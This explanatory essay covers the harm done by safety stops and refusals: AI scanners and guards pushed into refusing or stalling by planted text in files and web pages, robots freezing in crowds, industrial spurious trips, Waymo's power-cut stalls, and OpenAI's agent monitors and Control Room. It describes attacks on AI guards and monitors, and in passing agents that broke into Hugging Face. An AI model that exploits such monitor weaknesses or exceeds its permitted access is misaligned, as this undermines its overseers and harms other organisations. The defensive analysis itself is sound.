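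A flood can also hide a real attack. Suppose an attacker sends 18,200 decoys, less than 0.2% of the day's traffic, along with one genuine intrusion. With the usual 1,000 false flags, about 19,200 cases are waiting, and the twenty reviewers can read 1,920. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of reading the genuine case that day, even though the monitor flagged it correctly.

AI agents give attackers new ways to create this work. ESET warns that an attacker could steer an agent toward actions that need human approval and exploit the delay. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents and planted text in project files that made a safety check rate harmless actions as high-risk. The check had rated none that way before the text was added. The text stays in the project, so it can trigger the same false alarms for every developer whose agent reads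 those files.

### How to read a missing answer

The damage from a provoked refusal depends on how the rest of the system handles it. A *fail-open* system lets a case through when a check gives no verdict, and a *fail-closed* system blocks it. Cohen warns about scanners that fail open by treating "no answer" as "nothing found".

| If the scanner gets no answer | Malware | Harmless file | What an attacker can do |
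|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open: let the file through | Gets in unread | Arrives as usual | Add text to malware that provokes a refusal |
| Fail-closed: quarantine the file | Stays out | Waits until someone clears it | Flood the quarantine with harmless files that provoke refusals |

Zhou and colleagues tested an AI agent that shopped in a mock online store. A second model, the guard, had to approve each of the agent's actions. Hidden text on the store's pages made the guard reason for longer, raising its time per action from 1.3 seconds to 35. The researchers then gave the guard a 30-second limit and tested two rules for timeouts. When the system allowed actions that timed out, the agent completed six of ten tasks, compared with five without the attack, but it submitted a payment that the guard had not reviewed. When the system blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed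 three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to measure the drop in completed tasks precisely.

Failing closed does the least harm when the attacker owns the blocked content. If a malicious package makes the scanner refuse, quarantining it harms no honest user. Failing closed does much more harm when the attacker has planted text in something other people need, such as a shared project, a customer's support ticket or a company's own logs, because the quarantine itself is then a denial of service. Failing closed therefore makes sense for a scanner of newly uploaded packages. An assistant that answers staff questions from shared documents might do better to drop the document that caused the refusal and answer from the others.

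### Defences and their limits

The usual advice is to present a file to the model as evidence to examine, clearly separated from the operator's instructions. This helps against planted instructions, but Cohen and ESET both point out that today's models don't reliably separate instructions from data. The advice also does little when a filter outside the model reacts to a forbidden subject wherever it appears, or when the attacker's document contains no instructions. When Li and colleagues screened new documents with a filter for planted instructions, their attack still blocked 62% of questions on average across nine models.

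Operators can also treat a refusal as a warning. Suppose one package in 1,000 is malicious, and the scanner refuses to read 30% of malicious packages and 0.1% of harmless ones. A refused package then has a 23% chance of being malicious. By Elkan's rule, holding it is worthwhile if letting malware in is more than about three times as bad as delaying a harmless package, which it surely is. Frichette also recommends alerting staff to sudden rises in refusals. Attackers can respond by filling the quarantine with harmless files that provoke refusals. If each file takes five minutes to clear, a thousand of them would take 83 hours.

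A further check can clear most of the files. Software without any AI could have caught the June malware, which ran a program on installation even though the package was supposed to contain only type definitions (descriptions of data that have no reason to run anything). According to a description of the malware quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), other conventional checks could have caught it too. If such checks cleared 95% of the thousand files, people would have about four hours of work left. Conventional checks miss some well-disguised malware, which is why teams added language models. These checks are also little use to a system that answers questions from documents.

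A second language model is a more flexible backup but may refuse as well. In 2024, Shafran and colleagues found that a document made to block one model blocked at most 19% of questions on another. Two years later, Li and colleagues found that documents they had developed against the small Llama 3 8B blocked 83% of questions on GPT-5.2. They attribute this to the similar refusal rules of models from different companies. A second model is a better backup if it refuses for different reasons, as the locally run Qwen seems to have done in Cohen's test. Zhou and colleagues found that using a more capable model as the guard didn't solve the problem, because stronger models tended to follow the planted text more faithfully and reason for even longer.

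Finally, operators can limit how much work any one source creates. If each account can send at most 20 files a day to quarantine, an attacker needs fifty accounts to send a thousand a day. That deters casual attackers, but accounts are often easy to get, and the senders of network traffic can forge their addresses. A volume limit also doesn't stop a single document from tying up a shared guard. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, one document occupied the guard for over 12 minutes while other agents waited about two minutes each. Attackers can also exploit the limits themselves. If a company locks an account after ten failed logins, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out.

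## Robots that freeze in crowds

A crowd can leave a mobile robot with no permitted action, even when nobody is attacking it. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. Past a certain level of crowding, the planner (the software that chooses the robot's path) rates every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although a passable path usually exists.

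The problem is easy to state in terms of sets. Let *U* be the set of actions the robot can physically take, and let *F*₁, *F*₂, … *F*ₙ be the actions that each of *n* hazards forbids. The permitted actions are

*U* − (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ).

Each new hazard can only shrink the set of paths a robot considers safe, and a crowd can leave it with none. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes a common form of this problem, in which overcautious predictions of where each person might walk combine to cover all the free space.

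### Two pedestrians who close a corridor

Suppose a robot has to travel along a corridor 8 m wide. The robot and each pedestrian are circles with a radius of 0.3 m, so they collide if their centres come within 0.6 m of each other. The robot's predictions of each person's sideways position have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Its operator accepts a total collision risk of 1%, which the planner splits equally among the pedestrians. Each pedestrian then forbids the robot's centre a strip of the corridor that is

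2(0.6 + 0.5*z*) metres wide,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that an error in one direction exceeds with the probability allotted to that person.

The robot's centre can be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.7 m from the left wall, a range of 7.4 m. With one pedestrian, the whole 1% goes to that person, so *z* is 2.33 and the strip is 3.53 m wide, which leaves the robot plenty of room. With two pedestrians, each gets 0.5%, so *z* is 2.58 and each strip is 3.78 m wide. If they are 2.15 m and 5.85 m from the left wall, their strips run from 0.26 to 4.04 m and from 3.96 to 7.74 m. Together the strips cover the robot's whole range, so it stops, even though it is only 0.6 m wide and there are 3.1 m between the two people's bodies and 1.85 m between each person and the nearer wall.

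The robot freezes partly because the planner splits its 1% risk limit equally between the two pedestrians. If the robot kept close to the left wall, the nearer pedestrian would have to stray 1.25 m from the predicted position to hit it, which has a probability of about 0.6%. The other pedestrian is too far away to matter, so the total risk is within the limit, but the planner rejects the path because it allows only 0.5% for each pedestrian. Adding up the risks along each path would fix this mistake, but the robot would still freeze with three people 1.5, 4 and 6.5 m from the wall, because even the safest path would have a risk of more than 11%.

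### Why better individual prediction is not enough

One remedy is to predict each person's movements more accurately. The table shows how many well-placed pedestrians it takes to close the same corridor as the prediction error shrinks, with the 1% still split equally.

| Standard deviation of the error | Strip per person | Fewest people who can close the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3.78 m | 2 |
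| 0.25 m | 2.56 m | 3 |
| 0.1 m | 1.78 m | 5 |
| None | 1.20 m | 7 |

If a robot's forecast of how people will move leaves out the robot itself, it can find no way between seven people walking abreast about a metre apart, even if the forecast is otherwise perfect, because the gaps between their bodies are only 43 cm wide. A person coming the other way would still get through, since two neighbours would each move about 10 cm aside. The forecast doesn't include this wider gap because the neighbours move only when someone is coming.

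*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that if a planner treats people's future paths as fixed, each additional person leaves it less space for a route, even if it knows those paths exactly. Uncertainty about the paths can only make this worse. People avoid the problem through *joint collision avoidance*, adjusting their paths to one another. In the pedestrian recordings Trautman used, a group walking shoulder to shoulder spread out to let someone through.

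Trautman and Krause wrote that prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with" freezing. Their argument is convincing for crowds so dense that nobody could pass unless others made room, but it is too strong for moderate crowds. In the corridor, cutting the prediction error from 0.5 m to 0.1 m raises the number of people needed to block the robot from two to five, which could keep it moving for most of the day.

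### Predicting everyone together

To include the robot in the forecast, Trautman treats it as one more walker and predicts its path together with everyone else's. He rejects the alternative of assuming that people will make way for any path the robot takes, because the robot would then plan as if it controlled the crowd and would behave aggressively.

His method, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate probability distribution over each walker's possible paths. It multiplies these distributions together, and then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

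1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²).

Here *d* is the distance between the two walkers, *h* is about as close as pedestrians normally come to each other, and *α* is a number just below 1. If *α* is 0.99, a combination of paths that puts two walkers in the same spot keeps 1% of its weight. At a distance of *h* it keeps 40%, and at 3*h*, 99%. The planner searches for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its own path in that combination until the next update, about a tenth of a second later.

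For the row of seven people, this planner gives little weight to futures in which the robot runs into someone. It gives more weight to futures in which two people move slightly aside, because small deviations are common and the robot's destination is beyond the row. The robot therefore moves toward the space between those two people, which gives them a reason to make room.

### The dining-hall experiment

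Trautman tested this in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, and a journal article on the work appeared in 2015. Over about three months, he collected 488 lunchtime runs in which a wheeled robot tried to cross 6 m of floor at no more than 0.3 m per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners. The experiment compared three planners that look ahead, a reactive planner that chose the fastest speed with an acceptable risk of collision over the next half-second, and people steering by remote control.

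| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction of each person, with several possible goals | 126 | 63% |
| Joint prediction, with one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, with several possible goals | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | Not given |
| Human remote control | 85 | None |

Trautman followed a few metres behind the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot.

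Trautman had to stop the planner that used separate prediction more than twice as often as the one that used the simpler form of joint prediction, even though the separate planner had the better model of where each individual was going. Modelling cooperation evidently mattered more than modelling individuals well.

The planners did not face equally dense crowds, however. The separate planner made 16 of its 126 runs in the two densest groups, compared with 5 of 108 for the better joint planner. Trautman's counts for each density allow a correction. If the joint planners had faced the separate planner's mix of crowds and failed at their own rate in each, about 42% of the simpler joint planner's runs and 32% of the better one's would have been unsafe. This reduces the better planner's advantage over the separate planner from more than threefold to about twofold. Some of these groups contain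 only a few runs, so the corrected figures are rough. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all three planners usually failed, and the human operators also found steering extremely hard.

The runs also showed that a robot without a permitted path isn't necessarily safe. The separate planner acted as if nobody could see the robot, so the robot often crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The reactive planner literally froze, hardly moving until the crowd thinned out, and it completed no run with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

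Trautman judged the emergency stops himself and presumably knew which planner was running, so his judgments could have favoured his own method. Signs also warned diners about the robot, and the person following it may have made them more careful. This would have helped every planner, but perhaps most of all one that relies on people's cooperation.

### Steering away early and learning from simulation

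A robot can also avoid entering places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where approaching pedestrians will be a moment later and draws a boundary around those positions. The robot then makes the smallest turn that avoids this area, passing behind people where it can. In a simulation where one pedestrian walked toward the robot from 3 m away and stopped in front of it, the robot froze every time with three earlier methods and never with Frozone.

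That test provides little evidence about crowds. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% to 40% for the earlier methods. Frozone hands control to a learned policy when there is more than one person per square metre. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that no such method can eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

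Learned policies learn by trial and reward in simulated crowds. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a policy among 11 to 16 people in a 3 m square and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. They compared it with ORCA, a widely used geometric method that assumes each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision (*TASC*, 2026). The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

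| Method | 11 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learned policy | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| ORCA, given everyone's exact position and speed | 95% | 88% | 75% |
| SARL, an earlier learned policy | 47% | 28% | 10% |

The new policy froze less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, but with 21 people it touched someone in about one run in eight. It has mostly exchanged freezing for collisions, which may be acceptable for a light, slow robot but not for a heavy one. During training, Zhang and colleagues reduced the penalty for being close to people as the area around the robot filled up, so that many small penalties would not add up to make standing still the best choice.

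Learned policies can also fail abruptly in crowds denser than those they trained on. The new policy accounts for only a fixed number of the nearest people. Without that limit, its success rate stayed at 96% with 11 people but fell to 2% with 21.

### Safety filters with no solution

Many robots have a separate safety filter between the planner and the motors. Instead of just blocking an unsafe action, this kind of filter replaces it with the closest action it considers safe. A common design uses a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that measures the safety margin and reaches zero at the edge of danger. At each step, the filter requires

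*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now),

where *γ* sets how quickly the margin may shrink. If *γ* is 0.2, a robot with a margin of 1 m may lose at most 20 cm of it in the next step. The filter leaves the planned action unchanged if it meets this condition.

Suppose the robot is in a narrow passage with one person approaching from each end. Each person is 1 m beyond the minimum distance and moves 30 cm closer per step. To keep both margins beyond that minimum at 80 cm or more, the robot must move at least 10 cm away from each person. No action can do this because the people are on opposite sides, so the filter is *infeasible*. Weak motors can cause the same failure with only one person, for example if the robot must move 10 cm but can move no more than 5 cm per step. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*,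 derive tests for when safety rules and motor limits conflict in this way.

A safety filter returns no command when none satisfies all its constraints. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore lets the filter violate the safety condition at a penalty while keeping the motor limits fixed. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) similarly looks for the action that violates the constraints least. The robot can then keep moving, but it loses its safety guarantee in crowded conditions, where it most needs one.

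In simulations with 20 obstacles, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) found that adding such a filter to a learned policy cut collisions from 19.4% of runs to 10.8%. It attributes the remaining collisions partly to conflicting constraints and partly to the gap between continuous-time theory and control in discrete steps. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026), a simulated humanoid robot with a barrier-function filter spent 0, 35 and 106 time steps in collision among 5, 15 and 30 obstacles, respectively. Some runs also produced repeated "No Solution" messages, but the researchers did not count them. Even a filter that finds a solution may leave little room for error. A simulated drone in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) came within a millimetre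 of obstacles.

A frozen robot can regain a permitted action by accepting slightly more risk. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) start with a risk tolerance near zero and raise it only until some action becomes available, up to a fixed maximum. They measure risk by the average outcome among the worst cases, but the idea also works with the simple probabilities of the corridor example. With the risk split equally between two pedestrians, a path appears once the total allowance reaches about 1.24%, so a robot frozen at 1% needs only a small increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a dense enough crowd can still leave the robot with no permitted action at the maximum.

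Robots can also divide the work of avoiding one another. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) assigned more of each shared duty to the robots with more room to manoeuvre. In 320 simulated runs, this cut the share of steps with no solution from about 50% to 6.2%, and the share of runs with a safety violation from 74% to 15%. The result strongly supports cooperation among machines that follow a common program, but nobody can assign such duties to pedestrians.

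### Relying on people who may not cooperate

A robot that expects people to make room may hit someone who hasn't seen it. How much it has to rely on them depends on the crowd. Midway between the two pedestrians in the corridor, the collision risk is about 1.24% if neither reacts. If one in five of the people who would have strayed into the robot noticed it and corrected course, the risk would fall to the 1% limit. In the row of seven, the robot can't pass unless two people next to each other both move. If they act independently, each must be 99.5% likely to move to keep the collision risk at 1%. No robot should assume that in advance, so it has to watch what they do and be able to stop.

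Trautman answers the objection by arguing that the robot's observations override its expectation of cooperation. Suppose the robot starts 90% sure that a person will yield, and someone who will yield has an 80% chance of visibly moving aside in any half-second. If the person keeps walking straight, the robot's confidence falls to 64% after half a second and 26% after a full second. If the person walks at 1.3 m per second, the gap between them and Trautman's slow robot would shrink by 1.6 m in that second. His robot could stop almost instantly from its top speed. A faster or heavier robot would need more distance to stop, which a dense crowd doesn't provide, so it should expect less cooperation from the start.

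People overlook robots. The first version of the dining-hall robot, a low base with a single camera arm, was nearly invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so Trautman added more arms, a head with a tablet for a face, and a sun hat. He also tried a forerunner of ORCA, which assumes that everyone avoids collisions in a set way. It sometimes failed to respond to a person walking straight at the robot, partly because the tracking data were noisy, and he judged it unsafe even with one pedestrian.

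Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *HiCrowd* by running the same planners among simulated pedestrians who reacted to the robot and among replays of real pedestrians, who could not react. Their planner, HiCrowd, looks for a group heading in a useful direction and follows it. The table gives results for crowds based on recordings of real pedestrians. Runs that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision ran out of time.

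| Planner | Success, people react | Collisions, people react | Success, people don't react | Collisions, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Short-range planner without crowd-following | 98% | 0% | 76% | 9% |
| CrowdAttn, a learned policy | 100% | 0% | 55% | 44% |
| ORCA | 77% | 0% | 61% | 26% |
| SARL | 78% | 0% | 24% | 71% |

Testing only with cooperative pedestrians would have made all five planners look free of collisions. CrowdAttn and HiCrowd both succeeded every time in that test, but once people stopped reacting, CrowdAttn collided almost four times as often as HiCrowd. Following a group helps because the people in front have already made a path, so the robot relies less on others making way.

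Real pedestrians fall somewhere between those in the two tests, where the reacting pedestrians followed ORCA and dodged reliably and the replayed ones ignored the robot. In 20 trials in a busy science museum, Zhu and colleagues saw no collisions or freezing, although the robot often had to get past about ten people. However, a supervisor had to hold the robot's handle throughout, and visitors may have made way for the supervisor. Developers can also train and test robots among simulated pedestrians who don't cooperate at all. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a simulation in which 20 people avoid each other but ignore the robot, so a policy can't succeed by pushing forward and letting them dodge.

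People may also exploit a robot's caution by standing in its way. This happened once in the dining hall, when a playful diner noticed the robot turning on the spot to look for a clear path and kept stepping in front of it. One case is little evidence of how often people would do this, but anyone can hold up a robot that reliably stops for people, whether or not its planner predicts cooperation.

Making the robot bolder would discourage people from blocking it but endanger those who haven't noticed it, because its sensors can't always distinguish them from people who refuse to move. It is safer for the robot to take another route, ask the person to move or call a human operator. Waiting is also an option in a dining hall, but it can be much worse elsewhere, such as when a robotaxi stops in traffic.

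## Automatic stops and the harm of stopping

An automatic stop works only if the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no harm, and a way to reach it. A factory press halts when a hand crosses its light beam, and it can stay stopped indefinitely without injuring anyone. An aircraft is safe when parked with its engines off, but a pilot in flight has to reach a runway first, so an automatic engine shutdown could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A car can usually pull over within a minute, but if it stops in the middle of a junction, it blocks crossing traffic and ambulances.

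Industrial standards largely treat stopping as safe. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, explain that the safety standard IEC 61508 classes a *spurious trip*, a stop triggered when there was no danger, as a "safe failure". For the same reason, Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a tool for deciding whether fewer trips are worth the investment, rarely counts safety among the costs of a trip. Lundteigen and Rausand give two examples of spurious trips that are not safe: an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and a valve that closes on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits oil from gas and water. Even a harmless stop leads to a restart, which strains the equipment and gives people a chance to make mistakes.

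The harm of stopping affects how much suspicion should trigger a stop. Suppose stopping does harm *D* whether or not the danger is real, and continuing does harm *H* if it is. With *p* as the probability of danger, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *D* / *H*.

Stopping a press loses a minute's production, so even a tiny suspicion of danger justifies a stop. If stopping a car in a junction does a twentieth as much harm as the collision it would prevent, the car should stop only when a collision is more than 5% likely. If stopping is as harmful as the accident it would prevent, no level of suspicion justifies it.

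### Voting among sensors

Plants reduce spurious trips with voting logic, which sets how many sensors must trip to stop the plant. In a one-out-of-two system, either sensor can stop it. A two-out-of-two system requires both, and a two-out-of-three system requires any two.

Suppose each sensor develops a fault that falsely signals danger at a rate *s*, and technicians take a time *r* to repair it. A one-out-of-two system trips when either sensor fails this way, so its rate of false trips is 2*s*. A two-out-of-two system trips only if one sensor fails, at a rate of 2*s*, and the other fails during the repair, with a probability of about *sr*, so its rate is about 2*s*²*r*. In a two-out-of-three system, the first fault comes at a rate of 3*s* and either of the other two sensors can fail during the repair, so the rate is about 6*s*²*r*.

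Misses follow the opposite pattern. If each sensor misses a real danger with probability *m*, a one-out-of-two system misses it only when both sensors do (*m*²), while a two-out-of-two system misses it when either does (about 2*m*). A two-out-of-three system misses it when any two sensors do (about 3*m*²). The table uses one false signal per sensor per year, an eight-hour repair (about 0.0009 years) and a 1% miss rate.

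| Voting rule | Spurious trip rate | Example | Chance of a miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *s* | 1 a year | *m* | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 2*s* | 2 a year | *m*² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two out of two | 2*s*²*r* | 1 in about 550 years | 2*m* | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three | 6*s*²*r* | 1 in about 180 years | 3*m*² | 1 in about 3,300 |

According to Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture*, two-out-of-three voting has three times as many spurious trips as two-out-of-two and three times as many misses as one-out-of-two. But it has far fewer of both than a single sensor, which explains why it is popular despite its cost.

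The miss figures assume that technicians find a dead sensor quickly. Some faults stay hidden until the next periodic test. For these faults, the formulas in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) give an average chance of a miss about a third above *m*² and 3*m*², because every sensor is most likely to be dead just before a test.

The figures for spurious trips depend even more on the sensors failing independently. Ye adds a term *βs*, where *β* is the share of false signals that affect every sensor at once, for example because the sensors share a power supply. If *β* is 5%, the two-out-of-three system trips about once in 18 years instead of once in 180, and shared faults cause nine in ten of those trips. Two-out-of-three voting also tolerates the failure of one controller only while the controllers stay synchronized and can communicate reliably. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single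 Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three controllers failed.

In dense conditions, most spurious trips don't come from faults. Lundteigen and Rausand count "false demands" separately, such as a welding flame, or sunlight that a detector mistakes for a fire. They add these to the trip rate without reducing them for voting, because all the sensors are exposed to the same sunlight or flame.

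Suppose people weld near three flame detectors 100 times a year, and each detector reacts to 30% of the flames. If all three react to the same flames, the plant stops 30 times a year with or without voting. If they react independently, two-out-of-three voting reduces the stops only to about 22. If each reacts independently to 60% of the flames, voting raises the stops from 60 to about 65. Voting works well against faults because two faults rarely occur within the same eight hours, whereas a welding flame reaches all three detectors at once.

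A heat detector can help with false alarms from sunlight, which should not set it off. It helps less with welding, which produces real flame and heat, because neither kind of sensor can detect that someone lit the flame on purpose.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Cars that run the same software can also all react to one event at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

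Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is the safest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

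*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo didn't have that many cars in the city, although some accounts give a similar figure as a number of cars. The cars made about one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some may have been stuck behind other cars rather than waiting for an answer.

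According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo has a hotline for emergency crews who need a car moved, but it was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

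When one car waits at a dark junction, the delay is a few seconds and the check may prevent a crash. The power cut put the whole fleet in the same borderline situation within minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If each answer takes two minutes and 1,000 cars each ask once an hour, answering them takes about 33 operators. If each car asks every fifteen minutes, it takes about 133, which is more than Waymo employed.

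Waiting cars also add to the traffic that other cars have to get through. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were blocking one another, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately. He suspects that managing the queue poorly could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain, but he had no inside information.

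Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because the safety of a rule that tells a car to wait for an answer depends on staffing, and programmers who expected long waits could have told the car to pull over first.

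Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

Waymo met this standard better later that evening, when it suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was a much larger stop than that of any single car, but it was designed to get the cars out of the way. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

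Waymo then updated the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many people it had added or how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and it would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. A state law gave companies until July 1, 2026 to provide a line that lets emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

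Fewer confirmation requests should mean fewer stalled cars, but they could also mean more mistakes. Waymo's published account omits the most useful number, which is how often a remote worker's answer changed what the car would have done. The company told the city that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. If that is true and the crossings were independent, the true accident rate is probably below about 1 in 2,300 crossings. But some of those crossings followed a confirmation, so they are weaker evidence about cars that cross without one.

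### Stops on AI agents

An automatic stop can also interrupt an AI agent at a bad moment. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks agents built by outside developers. It monitors sensitive moments, such as when an agent transfers private data or makes destructive changes, and can halt the conversation. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove the agent did anything wrong.

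The service offers no general way to resume a halted conversation. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the work automatically, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode the agent is supposed to look for another approach. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action beforehand, so an action may be complete before anyone has a concern about it, and stopping the agent does not undo it. Someone has to check the agent's changes against the intended job.

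Suppose a company has an agent replace 100 stolen passwords after a break-in. Intruders also change passwords in bulk to take over accounts, so a monitor might well halt the agent after the sixtieth. The real intruder can still use the other forty. If the agent had disabled an old password but not yet installed the new one, the service that needs it also stops working. The monitor mainly checks consequential actions, which often do the most damage when left half-finished.

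Whether OpenAI can stop an agent depends on how the developer connects to the model. The automatic stop works when the service can recognize a new request as part of an earlier conversation. Some other requests only produce alerts, and one of OpenAI's interfaces isn't monitored this way. An alert marked as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer's software also has to stop carrying out the agent's actions.

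OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks internal research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains that a monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which checks the job's permission when it next requests model output and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

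The 35 seconds matter most when a monitor triggers the stop automatically. If people decide whether to stop the agent, OpenAI's time limits allow about an hour. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds, but 720 in an hour.

Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the system refuses all requests for model output from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent therefore can't escape by disabling it, but one technical fault can halt all of the company's frontier research jobs at once. A training run can usually restart from a saved copy, but a security system may not be able to wait. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models also depended on Control Room, an attacker could stop them by breaking it.

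### Responses short of a full stop

An operator who suspects an agent can do less than halt it for good.

| Response | What it preserves | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume | The work so far | The situation gets worse in the meantime |
| Reduce permissions | Reading, analysis and other low-risk steps | The agent needs the lost permission to leave things in order |
| Hand over to a weaker model | Routine progress | The weaker model can't finish what the stronger one began |
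| Ask a person | Every option | Many agents ask at once, or nobody is there |

A milder response can replace most full stops. Suppose a misbehaving agent would do 1,000 units of harm. Halting it does 50 units of harm whether or not it is misbehaving. Restricting it to reading files does 10 units of harm either way, but prevents 90% of the harm from misbehaviour. If the only choice is between halting and continuing, the operator should halt the agent once the chance of misbehaviour passes 5%. If the operator can also restrict the agent, restricting does the least expected harm when that chance is between about 1% and 40%, and halting does the least above 40%. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is 100 units for continuing, 50 for halting and 20 for restricting. The restriction helps most in crowded conditions, where there are many borderline inputs, because these tend to produce middling levels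 of suspicion.

OpenAI moved from a full stop to reduced permissions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It first paused model output for research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. Fairly quickly, it restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to see whether it could safely resume. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

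Switching to a weaker model works better for single questions than for long tasks. When Anthropic's service switches a biology question from Fable 5 to Opus 5, the user can read the answer and judge it. If the switch happens while an agent is halfway through reorganizing a database, the weaker model takes over a partly changed system and may misidentify the remaining steps.

Asking a person preserves the most options when there is little demand for help, but it is the first method to fail when demand is high. The system therefore needs a rule for when nobody replies. The rule for Waymo's cars was evidently to stay put. It would be better for a car to pull over after a short wait, and an agent could restore its files to the last version known to work.

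### Whether a halted AI task costs only time

Unlike a car, a software agent can stop with little risk during much of its work, though not all of it. If a monitor wrongly halts an agent that is drafting a report or editing a separate copy of some code, the user loses at most an afternoon. Stopping can also be right even when it does harm. If OpenAI had halted its agents before they got into Hugging Face, it would have ruined an evaluation but prevented a break-in at another company.

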